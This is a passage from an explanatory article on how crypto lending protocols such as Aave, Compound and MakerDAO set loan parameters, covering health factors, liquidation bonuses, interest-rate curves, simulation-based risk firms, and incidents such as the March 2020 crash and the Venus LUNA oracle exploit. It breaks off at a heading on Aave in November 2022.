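# Delegating parameter setting in crypto lending protocols to automated risk managers

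## How a crypto lending protocol works and which settings someone must choose

A crypto lending protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain that takes deposits of crypto tokens and lends them out against collateral, without a bank. Examples include Aave, Compound and Moonwell. Aave is the largest. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff study, put its holdings at about $34 billion in July 2025, half of the lending sector's total. The programs apply fixed rules to every loan, but people must choose how much a borrower may take against each token, when the collateral is forcibly sold, and what interest the borrower pays. At first, holders of a protocol's voting token made these choices one vote at a time. Since 2020 they have handed more of the choices to specialist risk firms, and later to software that changes settings within limits set by vote.

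### One loan, step by step

Depositors put a token such as USDC, a stablecoin that tracks the dollar, into a pool. They receive a receipt token that grows with interest, and they can withdraw whenever the pool has funds left. Borrowers borrow from the same pool after locking up collateral worth more than the loan. The excess is necessary because accounts are pseudonymous, with no credit scores and nobody to sue, so borrowers' only incentive to repay is to get their collateral back. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, holds the funds and records balances. It can't determine market prices itself, so it reads them from a price oracle, a service or contract that reports what each token is worth.

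The last party is the liquidator. When a loan gets too close to the value of its collateral, anyone may repay part of the debt in exchange for discounted collateral. In practice, liquidators are competing bots, which usually act within one block, about twelve seconds on Ethereum.

The test for "too close" is the health factor, which Aave's *Health Factor* page defines as

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

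The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. If the debt exceeds that share, the loan's health factor falls below 1 and liquidators may liquidate the loan.

A borrower who locks up 10 ETH at $2,000 each, with a liquidation threshold of 83%, and owes $14,000 has a health factor of 20,000 × 0.83 / 14,000, or about 1.19. The health factor reaches 1 if ether falls to about $1,687. Suppose the price is $1,680 when the first liquidation bot arrives. On Aave, a liquidator may repay up to half the debt while the health factor is above 0.95, and all of it at or below that level or when the collateral or the debt is under $2,000. The bot repays $7,000 and, with a liquidation bonus of 5%, collects $7,350 of ether. The borrower loses $350 to the bonus and keeps 5.625 ETH against a debt of $7,000, which brings the health factor back to 1.12.

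The bot keeps only part of the $350. LlamaRisk (2026), in *[ARFC] Liquidation Protocol Fee Increase for WBTC, WETH, and wstETH* describes the deductions. (LlamaRisk is a risk firm that Aave pays; ARFC, "Aave Request for Comments", marks a proposal open for discussion.) Aave's treasury takes 10% of the bonus on most collateral, and LlamaRisk proposed 20% for three of the largest tokens. The bot then pays transaction fees, loses some money on the price when it sells the ether, and spends part of the rest bidding in an auction for the right to go first.

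If ether falls below $1,400 before anyone acts, the collateral is worth less than the debt. The borrower then has no reason to repay, and no bot can profit by repaying the full debt. The shortfall is called bad debt, and depositors or the protocol must absorb it. The loss begins at a higher price, $1,470, because a liquidator must receive collateral worth the debt plus the 5% bonus, or 1.05 × $14,000 = $14,700. At $1,420, all ten ETH would cover only about $13,524 of repayment, leaving about $476 of the debt without collateral. The bots therefore have to liquidate the loan while ether is between $1,687 and $1,470, a fall of 13%.

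### Collateral settings

The loan-to-value limit, or LTV, caps how much a user can borrow when opening a loan. The liquidation threshold is slightly higher and applies for as long as the loan lasts. The gap between them gives the borrower some protection from liquidation if prices move. For weETH, a token that represents staked ether, Chaos Labs, in *[ARFC] weETH Risk Parameter Adjustment*, proposed an LTV of 77.5% and a threshold of 80%. Someone who borrows the maximum starts with a health factor of 1.03, and a price fall of just over 3% makes the loan eligible for liquidation.

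A threshold that is too high leaves the bots too little room to act. At 93%, the loan above would become liquidatable only when ether fell to about $1,505, which is $35 above the price at which losses start. If the threshold is too low, borrowers who were never in danger get liquidated; at 72%, liquidation would begin after a dip of less than 3%. Chiu and Danisman estimate that liquidated borrowers can lose 10–30% of the amount seized, counting both the penalty and the price recovery they miss. Changing the threshold also affects existing loans, whereas lowering the maximum LTV affects only new borrowing. Cutting the threshold below 70% would make the example loan liquidatable with ether still at $2,000.

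*Auto.gov* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains two general rules that are fairly uncontroversial: volatile tokens need lower limits, and thinly traded tokens need a larger bonus. An attacker can also push up the price of a thinly traded token, borrow against the inflated value and never repay the loan. Averaging the oracle's price over time makes this harder, but the average lags in a crash, so protocols compensate by lending less against the token. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (Sadeghi and Feinstein, 2026) describes this trade-off.

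The bonus has to cover the bots' costs. If it is too small, bots won't liquidate the loan, which can then become bad debt. LlamaRisk's review of 14,006 liquidations found the thinnest margins on BAL, a minor token that bots can sell only on exchanges where the sale itself moves the price; a higher treasury fee there would have produced bad debt. A market discount can also remove the incentive to liquidate, because a bot that seizes a token at 7% off and sells it at 7% below the oracle's price earns nothing. If the bonus is too large, borrowers overpay, and liquidation can even weaken the loan. With an 83% threshold, a bonus above about 20% would remove collateral so much faster than debt that each round would leave the loan weaker. In Aave V4, the newest version of the protocol, the bonus is no longer fixed and rises as the health factor falls.

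Caps limit totals instead of individual loans. A supply cap is the most of one token that a market will accept, and a borrow cap is the most it will lend. The proposal to list weETH, *[ARFC] Onboard weETH to Aave v3 on Ethereum*, started from the amount a seller could unload in one go without moving the price by more than the 7.5% liquidation penalty. It arrived at a supply cap of 8,000 weETH and set the borrow cap at a tenth of that. Too high a supply cap lets in more collateral than liquidators could sell. It also gives less protection if a hacker mints a token without limit, and Spark's *Supply Borrow Caps* page lists this protection as one reason to have supply caps. Too low a cap turns away deposits and the interest they would earn. Worse, once a supply cap is full, a borrower in trouble cannot add more of that token to rescue the loan.

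### The interest-rate curve

Interest depends on utilization, the share of deposited funds that is out on loan. At 100% depositors cannot withdraw, so the curve is gentle up to a chosen point, the kink, and steep after it. Aave's developer documentation gives the formula, set separately for each token:

- up to the kink: rate = base + slope1 × utilization / kink
- above the kink: rate = base + slope1 + slope2 × (utilization − kink) / (1 − kink)

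In September 2026, LlamaRisk listed a kink of 94%, a slope1 of 4.10% and a base rate of zero for USDC on Aave's main Ethereum market. At 93% utilization, the formula gives 4.10% × 93/94, or about 4.06% a year (LlamaRisk's table has 4.05%, presumably from an unrounded utilization). If slope2 were 40%, the rate at 97% utilization, halfway between the kink and 100%, would be 4.10% + 20%, or 24.1%. Few borrowers will keep their loans at that rate for long. This is intended, because repayments and new deposits attracted by the yield return cash to the pool.

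With a kink of 94%, only 6% of deposits are available for withdrawal in normal times. A lower kink keeps more in reserve but leaves more money idle. If slope2 is too flat, borrowing stays cheap and the pool can stay drained. If it is too steep, a brief shortage can cause heavy losses for borrowers who did nothing unusual, and the interest they accrue also lowers their health factors.

Slope1 and the base rate compete with rates elsewhere, and borrowers respond to small changes. Over a few days around the start of September 2026, Aave raised the base rate on USDe, another dollar token, from zero to 2%. On the main market, 86 accounts cut their USDe debt by $107 million and borrowed a little over half that amount in other stablecoins. The curve doesn't adjust to rates in the rest of the market, which is its main flaw according to *Adaptive Money Market Interest Rate Strategy Utilizing Control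 Theory* (2024). Historically, people have fixed this by changing the curve themselves.

### Looping

Many borrowers use their loans to buy more of the collateral, deposit it, and borrow again, which is called looping. A borrower who starts with $20,000 at an LTV of 80% can borrow $16,000 in the first round, $12,800 in the second, and so on, with total collateral approaching $100,000. In general, total collateral can approach 1 / (1 − LTV) times the borrower's own money, which is 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95%.

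Protocols allow limits near 95% when the collateral and debt move together in price. Typically, a borrower deposits wstETH, a liquid staking token (a tradable claim on staked ether, whose value in ether grows with staking rewards), and borrows ether. Changes in ether's dollar price hardly affect the position, since both sides move with ether. But at ten times leverage, a borrower with $20,000 holds $200,000 of wstETH against $180,000 of debt, and with a liquidation threshold of 95% the health factor is 1.06. The position can be liquidated if wstETH falls a little over 5% against ether, or if the oracle reports that it has.

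Loopers are also very sensitive to the interest-rate curve. If staking pays 3% and borrowing costs 2.5%, the tenfold position earns 10 × 3% − 9 × 2.5% = 7.5% a year on the borrower's own money. At a borrowing rate of 4%, it loses 6% a year. A rate change affects all loopers at once, so they tend to close their positions together.

Chiu and Danisman looked for accounts that borrowed, swapped into more collateral and borrowed again within about two days. These loops made up about 20% of the volume borrowed on Aave V3 on Ethereum between January 2023 and May 2025, but came from only 2% of active users. Loopers had a median health factor of 1.44, compared with 1.84 for other borrowers, and a median of two liquidations, compared with one. Pedersen, Jensen and Ross, in *The Structural Shift in DeFi Lending*, measured outstanding debt instead of new borrowing. At the peak in August 2025, over 65%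 of debt on Aave V3 and its close copy SparkLend was in positions where collateral and debt were correlated, and less than 15% of borrowers' total equity backed that debt. They also found that most users were well below the maximum leverage. Even so, a large part of the lending business now relies on the assumption that a few pairs of tokens will keep moving together.

### Changing a setting by vote

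The protocol's DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) has authority over all these numbers. It consists of the holders of the protocol's voting token, who decide on its rules and spending. On Aave, an ordinary change takes thirteen days, according to Aave's governance documentation. The proposal spends four days on a public forum. A first vote then takes place off the blockchain, with a one-day delay and three days of voting. The proposer submits the change as executable code, a security firm checks it, and a second vote on the blockchain takes another four days. The change then goes through a one-day timelock, a compulsory delay between approval and execution. The process took 19 days until a rewrite by TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] Governance Framework v2* dropped a preliminary round. Approved contractors can make simple changes in about five days through a shorter process.

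The delays give depositors time to leave if they dislike a change, and give a group of emergency keyholders time to cancel a malicious or faulty one. But a delayed change comes too late to help in a market crash. When LlamaRisk tested whether delayed liquidations would have caused losses, it followed each loan for 100 blocks, about 20 minutes, which it considered the relevant period, while thirteen days is more than 90,000 blocks.

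Fixed settings can withstand a crash if someone chose them well beforehand. LlamaRisk checked 465 positions in this way, all backed by Aave's deepest collateral, and only ten fell short, by about $0.55 million in total. Those figures include the crash of October 10, 2025. Problems arise when a token's market changes but its settings do not. In January 2021 an Aave user proposed a higher liquidation threshold for the protocol's own token, and forum members debated it for three weeks before rejecting it. Xu and colleagues, who describe this case, found that Aave's risk settings often stayed constant from 2021 to 2023 while volatility, trading volume and utilization swung widely. Voters who know they cannot react in time can set wide margins, which limit how much borrowers can borrow, or narrow ones, which expose depositors to a greater risk of loss.

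Lending protocols also have many settings, because each token has its own set in each market, and the same token can have different settings on different blockchains. LlamaRisk's routine stablecoin update in September 2026 raised slope1 by 0.2 percentage points in fifteen pools across eleven deployments. Venus, another lending protocol, once needed a manually prepared proposal for every risk update, according to its *Risk Oracles and Risk Stewards* page. Few token holders have the time or data to judge such proposals, so in practice most of them were approving a risk firm's numbers.

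## 2018 to 2022: Token-holder votes give way to simulation firms

Token holders voted on loan settings at MakerDAO before they did at Compound or Aave. MakerDAO's borrowers lock up collateral, usually ether, in a contract called a vault and receive newly created Dai, a dollar stablecoin. Holders of the MKR token vote on how much collateral a vault needs, what fee the borrower pays, how much Dai may exist against each kind of collateral, and how liquidation auctions run. They also bear the losses if the protocol ends up with bad debt, because it then creates and sells new MKR, which dilutes existing holders.

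*Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) describes governance polls, which gauge opinion, and executive votes, which change the protocol. An executive vote takes effect once it has more MKR than the last successful one, so abstaining amounts to voting against the change. By August 2021 MakerDAO had held 595 polls and 91 executive votes. Teams of risk experts, at first employed by the Maker Foundation, suggested the parameter values. Kjaeer calls low turnout a serious problem because an attacker needs fewer tokens to win.

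On other protocols, developers still chose the settings. Compound launched in 2018 but did not replace its administrator with votes by holders of its COMP token until April 2020, according to Messari, a crypto research firm. When OpenZeppelin (2020) audited Aave's code in January 2020, Aave's team could change liquidation thresholds, bonuses and interest-rate curves, and the auditors warned that users had to trust the team completely until a voting system was in place.

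### March 12, 2020

On March 12, 2020, as the pandemic hit financial markets, ether fell 43% in a day, from $194 to $111. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* describes what followed. So many people tried to move funds that Ethereum ran out of room for their transactions, and the average fee rose more than sixfold. Price oracles also send their updates as transactions, so those were delayed too. MakerDAO's oracle still reported $166 when ether was trading near $130. At first, this gave some borrowers time to add collateral. Then the update arrived, and the reported price dropped by more than 20% at once. Services that automatically top up vaults had no chance to act because the price had jumped past their trigger points.

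About 1,200 vaults became eligible for liquidation, which set off 4,447 auctions, according to MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020). MakerDAO auctioned the collateral in lots of up to 50 ETH, whereas Aave sold collateral at a fixed discount. In the first phase of a MakerDAO auction, bidders offered rising amounts of Dai until a bid covered the debt plus a 13% penalty. In the second phase, they competed by accepting less ether for that amount, and the remaining ether went back to the borrower.

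A vault might hold 50 ETH against a debt of 5,000 Dai, with ether at $130. The auction aims to raise 5,650 Dai. In a normal auction, a bidder might pay that for 45 ETH, worth $5,850, and the borrower would get the other 5 ETH back. But if only one bid arrives, it wins after ten minutes, however small it is. On March 12, some bidders won by offering almost nothing, in many cases the smallest unit of Dai. In this example, such a bidder would get 50 ETH almost for free, the borrower would get nothing back, and 5,000 Dai would remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

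Near-zero bids could win because there were only about four bidders, which MakerDAO calls keepers. The Maker Foundation's keeper broke down in the congestion and could not bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, which was scarce because borrowers were buying it to repay their debts. Its price reached $1.126. The other two keepers submitted the near-zero bids. In Kjaeer's data, fewer than 30% of the auctions on those two days raised enough to cover the debt, compared with 97% before the crash. Glassnode counted over $8 million of ether sold for nothing.

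MakerDAO held its weekly governance call that day, and participants discussed the problem while it was happening. According to *Episode 77* (2020), MakerDAO's summary of the call, one participant explained that a bid of zero was valid and that "someone is getting a lot of ETH for free." Another proposed a minimum price of perhaps half the market value. But every change had to wait out the governance delay, and Cyrus, who led the risk discussion, told the others there was "nothing we can do for 24 hours." Another participant estimated that a better auction design would take three months to build.

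On March 13, MKR holders voted to extend the time a bid must stand from ten minutes to six hours, and to raise the lot size from 50 to 500 ETH so that keepers would need fewer transactions. Because of the 24-hour governance delay, neither change could take effect before March 14. On March 15, MakerDAO's *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed cutting the borrowing fee from 4% to 0.5% to encourage people to create more Dai, shortening the governance delay to four hours, and activating a module that can freeze liquidations. MKR holders later added USDC as collateral because its price does not move with ether's.

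The shortfall was about 5.4 million Dai. By March 29 the protocol had sold 20,980 new MKR for 5.3 million Dai. MKR holders therefore paid for the bad debt, but in September 2020 they voted against compensating the borrowers who had lost all their ether, as The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reported.

Until that day, a token holder who checked the record before voting would have found no reason to object to the auction settings. Nearly every earlier auction had covered its debt, and a ten-minute bidding window works well when transactions go through in seconds. MakerDAO later replaced the auctions with ones in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. *StableSims* (2022) tested the new design's incentives by simulating borrowers and several types of keeper.

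### The first study of Compound

Compound had commissioned a simulation of its own from Gauntlet, a firm that applies methods from algorithmic trading to blockchain protocols. Gauntlet published the results on February 29, 2020, twelve days before ether's price collapsed. Robert Leshner, Compound's chief executive, told The Block that the report would improve how "we and eventually the community" managed the risk settings.

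In *An Analysis of the Market Risk to Participants in the Compound Protocol*, Kao, Chitra and colleagues (2020) studied whether Compound would stay solvent if it grew and ether became more volatile. Compound used a single number, the collateral factor, as both the loan-to-value limit and the liquidation threshold. The collateral factor for ether was 75%, and the liquidation bonus was 5%. The study used an agent-based simulation, in which many simulated market participants, each following its own simple rules, react to prices and to each other. Gauntlet ran Compound's real contract code inside a simulated copy of Ethereum so that the results would include the effects of rounding errors and other quirks of the code.

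The method has the same basic steps in most later work.

First, the modeler generates price paths. Kao and colleagues used geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model for asset prices:

dS = μS dt + σS dW

Here S is the price, μ is its average drift, σ is its volatility and dW is a small random shock. In each short interval the price moves by a random percentage, and a larger σ means larger moves. In its later study of Aave, Gauntlet simulated prices for many tokens at once, with correlations taken from past data. Chaos Labs, which Aave hired in November 2022, used a model in which large moves tend to follow large moves, as they do in real markets.

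The modeler then creates simulated borrowers. In the Compound study, they all deposited ether and borrowed Dai, and Kao and colleagues based the amount of collateral each borrower held on Compound's historical records.

Next comes slippage, the loss a seller takes because a large sale pushes the price down. Kao and colleagues used a linear rule:

Δp(q) = I × σ × q

where q is the amount sold and I is a constant that they estimated from the Coinbase Pro order book. Selling twice as much, or selling when the market is twice as volatile, doubles the loss per unit.

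Simulated liquidators then check every loan as prices change. A liquidator repays part of a loan only if the bonus exceeds the total of slippage, the exchange's trading fee and the transaction fee. It then sells the collateral immediately. Kao and colleagues chose this as the worst case because a wave of immediate sales pushes prices down further. At the end of the simulated day, the program records any debt that exceeds its collateral, then repeats the process with a new price path.

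Kao and colleagues ran 30 simulations of Compound for each combination of volatility and total debt, assuming $100 million in daily ether trading. They counted a run as a failure if more than 1% of the debt lacked enough collateral. Ether's daily volatility was about 3% at the time and had peaked at about 20%. They found that at 20% volatility, Compound could grow to at least ten times its $25 million of stablecoin debt with less than a 1% chance of default. Trouble appeared at volatilities of around 45%.

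Thirty runs are too few to support "less than 1%" for any single combination, because a market that fails 5% of the time would get through 30 runs without a failure about one time in five. Most neighboring combinations also had no failures, which makes the results as a whole more convincing than any single one.

The simulations covered volatility of up to 50% a day, so the crash's 43% fall was within their range. But Kao and colleagues held transaction fees constant and found them an insignificant cost for liquidators. On March 12, liquidators couldn't get transactions through the network, their software broke, and they ran out of Dai. Compound's fixed bonus did protect it from one of MakerDAO's problems. A lone liquidator on Compound could collect only $105 of collateral for each $100 repaid, whereas a lone bidder at MakerDAO could set its own price.

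### When the bonus is too small

The model produces bad debt because its liquidators act only when they would profit. Suppose a borrower owes $100,000 against $120,000 of a thinly traded token with a liquidation threshold of 83%. The health factor is 0.996, so anyone may liquidate the loan. The liquidation bonus is 5%, but the only buyers for the token pay 7% less than the oracle price. A liquidator who repays half the debt, $50,000, receives tokens with an oracle value of $52,500 and can sell them for $48,825. The liquidator would lose $1,175 before fees, so nobody liquidates the loan. If the token then falls another 20%, the collateral is worth $96,000 and the protocol has $4,000 of bad debt.

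With a 10% bonus, the same liquidator would receive $55,000 of tokens, sell them for $51,150 and make $1,150. The loan would then have $50,000 of debt against $65,000 of collateral. After the same 20% fall, the collateral would still be worth $52,000, enough to cover the debt. But the borrower would lose $5,000 to the bonus instead of $2,500.

The result is different if the 7% loss comes from the size of the sale. Under the linear rule, a smaller sale loses a smaller percentage, so a liquidator can still profit by repaying less. The liquidator profits most by repaying about $17,000, at which point slippage uses up half the bonus and leaves about $425 before fees. That repayment brings the health factor back to 1.02. Whether this loan goes bad therefore depends on whether the modeler assumes that anyone will pay close to the oracle price for even a small amount.

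### Value at risk and the search for settings

Each simulation produces one possible loss, and risk firms summarize thousands of these losses in a single number called value at risk, or VaR. *Aave V3 Risk Parameter Methodology* (Haimovich and Goldberg, 2023), the Chaos Labs method paper, defines VaR as the 99th percentile of the protocol's losses from underwater loans over 24 hours. Haimovich and Goldberg run 10,000 simulations, sort the losses from smallest to largest and take the 9,900th. They then add batches of 10,000 simulations, recalculating after each, until the result barely changes.

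If VaR is $1 million, losses exceed $1 million on about one simulated day in a hundred. VaR doesn't measure how large those losses could be. If 99.5% of the simulations end with no loss and the rest end with a loss of $100 million, VaR is zero.

Liquidations at risk, or LaR, applies the same idea to the amount of collateral that liquidators would seize. *Risk Management Process*, a document from another risk firm, Chainrisk, also takes the 99th percentile of that amount. The distinction matters because borrowers bear the cost of a liquidation, while lenders or the DAO bear the cost of bad debt. Gauntlet at first combined both in a single VaR figure. When it separated them on its Aave dashboard, it told users that VaR would look much lower because most of the capital at risk was in liquidations.

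Firms also define VaR differently. Gauntlet's *Frequently asked questions* page defines it as the bad debt to expect on a day of severe, correlated price falls, with scenarios based on the worst past drops. This is an expected loss in chosen bad scenarios rather than a percentile of all simulated days, so Gauntlet's and Chaos Labs' figures for the same market aren't directly comparable.

It is also hard to check VaR against actual losses. When Gauntlet introduced a new method, it said the old one had implied a risk of nearly seven figures on Aave V2, while actual bad debt had stayed below $1,000 a day over two weeks. But VaR describes losses on bad days, so two calm weeks couldn't show whether the old figure was far too high or about right.

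The last step is to search for the best settings. A higher liquidation threshold or a lower bonus attracts borrowers, and borrowing earns interest for depositors and fees for the protocol, but both changes can increase bad debt. Chainrisk writes the problem as

maximize U(s) subject to VaR(s) ≤ K

where s is a set of parameters, U(s) is expected profit divided by VaR, and K is the largest acceptable VaR. Haimovich and Goldberg also recommend only settings that keep VaR below a fixed limit. They test many candidates in a fast simulator and then check the chosen settings against a copy of the real blockchain.

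K depends on how much risk lenders and token holders are willing to take, so no simulation can determine it. Gauntlet planned to ask Aave's token holders about their risk appetite every quarter and to follow their answer in its recommendations, according to a proposal on Goverland, a site that tracks DAO votes.

### Gauntlet at Aave

Gauntlet was Aave's risk manager from 2020 until it quit in 2024, according to DL News' *Aave's $1.6m risk adviser Gauntlet calls it quits over 'inconsistent' DAO objectives*. In April 2021 it published *Aave Market Risk Assessment*, a simulation of the whole protocol. The simulation applied two lessons from the crash by making transaction fees rise with ether's volatility and allowing network congestion to delay liquidators. It also modeled how each sale of collateral pushed prices down for later sellers, so that one liquidation could trigger another.

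In almost 6,000 simulation runs, bad debt stayed below 1% of collateral across the protocol and below 5% for every token. The most surprising result was that liquidation bonuses above 15% left the protocol as a whole less well collateralized when volatility was high, although a middle range was safe. A larger bonus attracts liquidators, but it also takes more collateral out of each loan. Gauntlet advised Aave not to use the bonus as its main tool for managing risk.

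The firm then proposed to do this work continuously. In Cannon (2021), in *Dynamic Risk Parameters*, Gauntlet offered to manage the risk settings of every token on Aave V2, the protocol's version at the time. It promised to improve depositors' returns and borrowers' access to credit without increasing the share of bad debt in its simulations. The fee for a quarter was

log₁₀(number of assets) × total borrowing × 0.025% / AAVE price

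With 26 assets, $6 billion of borrowing and a token price of $376, Gauntlet's fee came to 5,645 AAVE, or about $2.1 million. The fee rose in proportion to total borrowing, which higher limits encourage. Aave would pay part of it in a stream over six months, which token holders could vote to cancel. The proposal passed on August 9, 2021, with 60.57% in favor, a narrow margin for a vote on a contractor.

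Gauntlet could only recommend changes, and each batch still had to pass through Aave's forum and both votes. In its first few months, it took seven batches through this process, totaling 102 changes to 21 tokens. When its contract came up for renewal, Gauntlet argued in Aave's *Q2 Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) that, to speed up changes, the DAO should create a "riskAdmin" role that could change settings directly, for example to adjust liquidation bonuses during a crash.

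The renewal proposal also put a value on the firm's work, $23.1 million a year. The parts add up as follows.

| Claimed benefit | Value per year | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller liquidation bonuses | $1.4 million | $218,141 saved by borrowers since late August, scaled up to a year |
| Smaller losses in a crash | $5.3 million | Simulated savings in one event as severe as March 2020 |
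| More interest for depositors | $5.6 million | An estimate based on a 1.1-point rise in borrowing relative to collateral |
| Higher borrowing limits in calm markets | $10.8 million | An example that assumes Gauntlet already had the riskAdmin role |

Almost half of the total would come from a power that Aave had not granted, and the second line counts a rare crash as if it happened every year. Only the $218,141 came from liquidations that had taken place. Gauntlet also reported that it had reduced VaR by 14%, but that figure came from the same simulations it used to choose the settings. The work may still have had value, but voters had little independent evidence to judge it by. They approved the one-year renewal for 16,412 AAVE, about $5 million, with 468,453 votes in favor and none against.

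Gauntlet usually recommended looser limits, as its work at Compound shows. According to Gauntlet's *Impact Measurement Part Four*, the firm carried out 13 proposals there between November 2021 and July 2022, and all but one, a cut to two minor tokens, raised collateral factors. Compound had no insolvencies in that period even though the market fell sharply, which is good evidence that the old limits had been stricter than necessary. It is weaker evidence of how close the new limits came to causing losses.

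### A simulation with a reassuring result

By 2022 new protocols were using simulations to choose their settings before launch. In *A multi-asset, agent-based approach applied to DeFi lending protocol modelling*, Chaudhary and Pinna (2022), who had contact addresses at Polygon and 0VIX, studied 0VIX, a lending protocol about to open on the Polygon blockchain. They found that less than 0.1% of the protocol would default even if the hourly volatility of ether, bitcoin and MATIC, Polygon's own token, rose more than tenfold.

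Kao and colleagues' simulation of Compound had one collateral token and one borrowed token. Chaudhary and Pinna gave each simulated user a random mix of ether, bitcoin, MATIC and the stablecoin USDC as collateral and as debt. They typically simulated 1,000 users, with an average of $5,000 each after subtracting debt and an average debt of 60% of collateral. For price paths, they took random one-day pieces from three years of minute-by-minute data and scaled them to the volatility they wanted to test, which preserves some features of real markets that Brownian motion leaves out. They ran 1,000 simulations for each set of parameters.

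At every price change, a liquidator chose the most profitable pair of tokens for each unhealthy loan and repaid at most half of the loan. Slippage followed Kao and colleagues' linear rule.

The paper also derives a general formula for the point at which a large bonus makes liquidation weaken a loan. Liquidation makes the loan safer only if

debt / collateral < 1 / (1 + bonus)

With a 5% bonus the limit is about 95%, and with a 10% bonus it is about 91%. The simulations confirmed the formula, as borrowers began going underwater in large numbers close to the predicted limit. The formula is probably the paper's most useful result, because it does not depend on the price model and holds for any lending protocol that pays a bonus this way.

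The 0.1% figure depends on much more. It applies to the parameter values that Chaudhary and Pinna suggested after searching for ones that kept loans collateralized in the simulator. 0VIX had no users yet, so they could not check the simulated borrowers against real ones.

The market in the model was also very deep compared with the loans. Chaudhary and Pinna assumed that buyers would absorb $100 million of sales in pairs that included MATIC and $1 billion in the others. A typical user owed about $7,500, so a liquidator would sell roughly $4,000 of collateral at a time, which hardly moves a market of that size. The case of a 5% bonus and 7% slippage would therefore almost never occur in the model. They report that the protocol could grow from $100 million to $1 billion without much more risk, but that result also assumes fixed market depth.

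Users in the model never added collateral, repaid or withdrew, which is why each simulation lasted only one day. This assumption probably made the results more pessimistic in one way, since real borrowers often rescue their loans. Kjaeer found that MakerDAO borrowers saved 54% of the debt at risk even during the March 2020 crash. But the assumption also left out the risk of lenders rushing to withdraw their deposits.

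The historical tests were also fairly mild. Chaudhary and Pinna describe MATIC's worst day as a 14% fall. They also test a "COVID crash" day, which they date to February 20, 2020, about when stock markets began to slide. Ether's 43% fall, which did the damage at MakerDAO, came three weeks later, so unless the date is a mistake, their test left it out.

### What the simulations take for granted

Price paths in these models depend on past correlations, and Haimovich and Goldberg calculate them from the previous 30 days. This works if tokens keep moving together as they did last month, but in a crash, tokens that usually move separately often fall at the same time. Prices that usually move together can also separate. If a stablecoin has held its dollar price for 30 days, the model will almost never generate a path in which it loses that price, so a borrower with stablecoin collateral will look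 nearly riskless.

Haimovich and Goldberg also assume that liquidity on decentralized exchanges stays roughly constant for the next day and that liquidations don't affect prices. They argue that past prices already include the effect of Aave's liquidations, because Aave was operating when they were recorded. That is reasonable as long as Aave's loans stay about the same size relative to the market, but if the loans grow faster than trading does, past prices will understate how far a wave of liquidations can push prices down. Gauntlet's Aave study did model the effect of liquidations on prices, so the assumption makes simulations faster but isn't necessary to the method.

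Finally, all of them rely on the oracle price being correct. In its Aave study, Gauntlet explicitly assumed that oracle risk was negligible because Aave used Chainlink, which had so far avoided catastrophic failures. Yet Glassnode reported that Chainlink's ether price had stalled for hours on March 12, 2020. Gauntlet also noted in the study that oracle attacks had already happened many times in decentralized finance, including at Compound. An attacker who can move the reported price does not need the market to crash, so simulating more price paths would not have revealed the danger. Some of the losses that followed came from such attacks.

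## 2020 to 2024: Losses the simulations missed, and the dispute over who decides

### Compound, November 2020: Dai at $1.30

Compound's price feed relied on a single reporter account to post the price of every token, according to OpenZeppelin's July 2020 audit. The feed checked each price only against Uniswap, a decentralized exchange, and accepted any price within a fixed margin of Uniswap's. An earlier version had used a median.

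On November 26, 2020, Dai rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied the reporter's prices. The feed accepted the price, so either Dai had also risen on Uniswap or the feed allowed a wide gap between the two prices. At a collateral factor of 75%, for example, a borrower with $100,000 of USDC could owe up to $75,000. A debt of 70,000 Dai was within that limit when Dai was worth $1, but at $1.30 it counted as $91,000 and anyone could liquidate the loan. Liquidations that day came to $88 million, according to The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations*. Earlier that year, $6.3 million in a day had been a lot for Compound.

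Borrowers bore the loss. Compound uses the reported price to calculate how much collateral a liquidator receives, so a liquidator who repaid one Dai at the peak collected $1.30 plus an 8% bonus, or about $1.40. MakerDAO's voters had refused to compensate borrowers after March 2020, but COMP holders agreed to in September 2021, by 1.68 million votes to 0.1 million. Compound's *Distribute DAI to Users Affected in the DAI Liquidations* (2021) set the payment at 8% of the 85.2 million Dai that liquidators had repaid, or 6.8 million Dai. This refunded the bonus but not the inflated price, so a borrower liquidated at the peak had overpaid by about 40 cents per Dai and got 8 cents back.

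The faulty setting was the price source, which Compound's own developers had chosen without a risk firm's recommendation. Kao and colleagues had simulated borrowers who owed Dai, but they shocked the price of ether, not Dai. Running their simulator with Dai at $1.30 would have taken little work and shown how many loans were exposed. It would not have led to a better collateral factor, though, because a lower factor would also have lowered the borrowing limit, leaving borrowers near it just as exposed. The price feed itself had to change, for example by adding more sources or capping the price of a stablecoin.

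### Venus, May 2022: a price feed that stopped

Venus accepted LUNA, the token behind the stablecoin TerraUSD, as collateral and read its price from Chainlink. TerraUSD's collapse in May 2022 also brought down LUNA. According to Venus Protocol, the Chainlink feed reached a built-in minimum at about 09:20 UTC on May 12 and stopped at $0.107 while LUNA's market price kept falling.

Anyone could now buy LUNA for about a cent and deposit it at a value of more than ten cents. Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). At a cent each, the tokens were worth $2.3 million, but Venus counted them as more than $24 million of collateral and lent the accounts about $13.5 million. The Venus team noticed the price gap after four hours and paused the protocol almost two hours later. The shortfall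 was about $14.2 million, which Venus planned to cover over time from a $15 million risk fund.

The Venus account describes the protocol's LUNA settings as "deemed to be safe" but does not name who recommended them. The settings may have been reasonable when chosen. But once the reported price was more than ten times the real one, any loan-to-value limit above about 9% made the trade profitable, and that threshold kept shrinking as LUNA fell.

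The problem was the feed's minimum price of $0.107, so simulating more LUNA prices would not have exposed it. Someone had to read how the feed worked and ask what would happen if LUNA fell below that minimum. A low supply cap would have limited the loss even if nobody had noticed the problem. Venus's remedies were a monitor that sends an alert when a feed stops or deviates from the market price, a backup feed, and an automatic pause for any market without a backup.

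### Aave, November 2022: borrowing CRV to sell it

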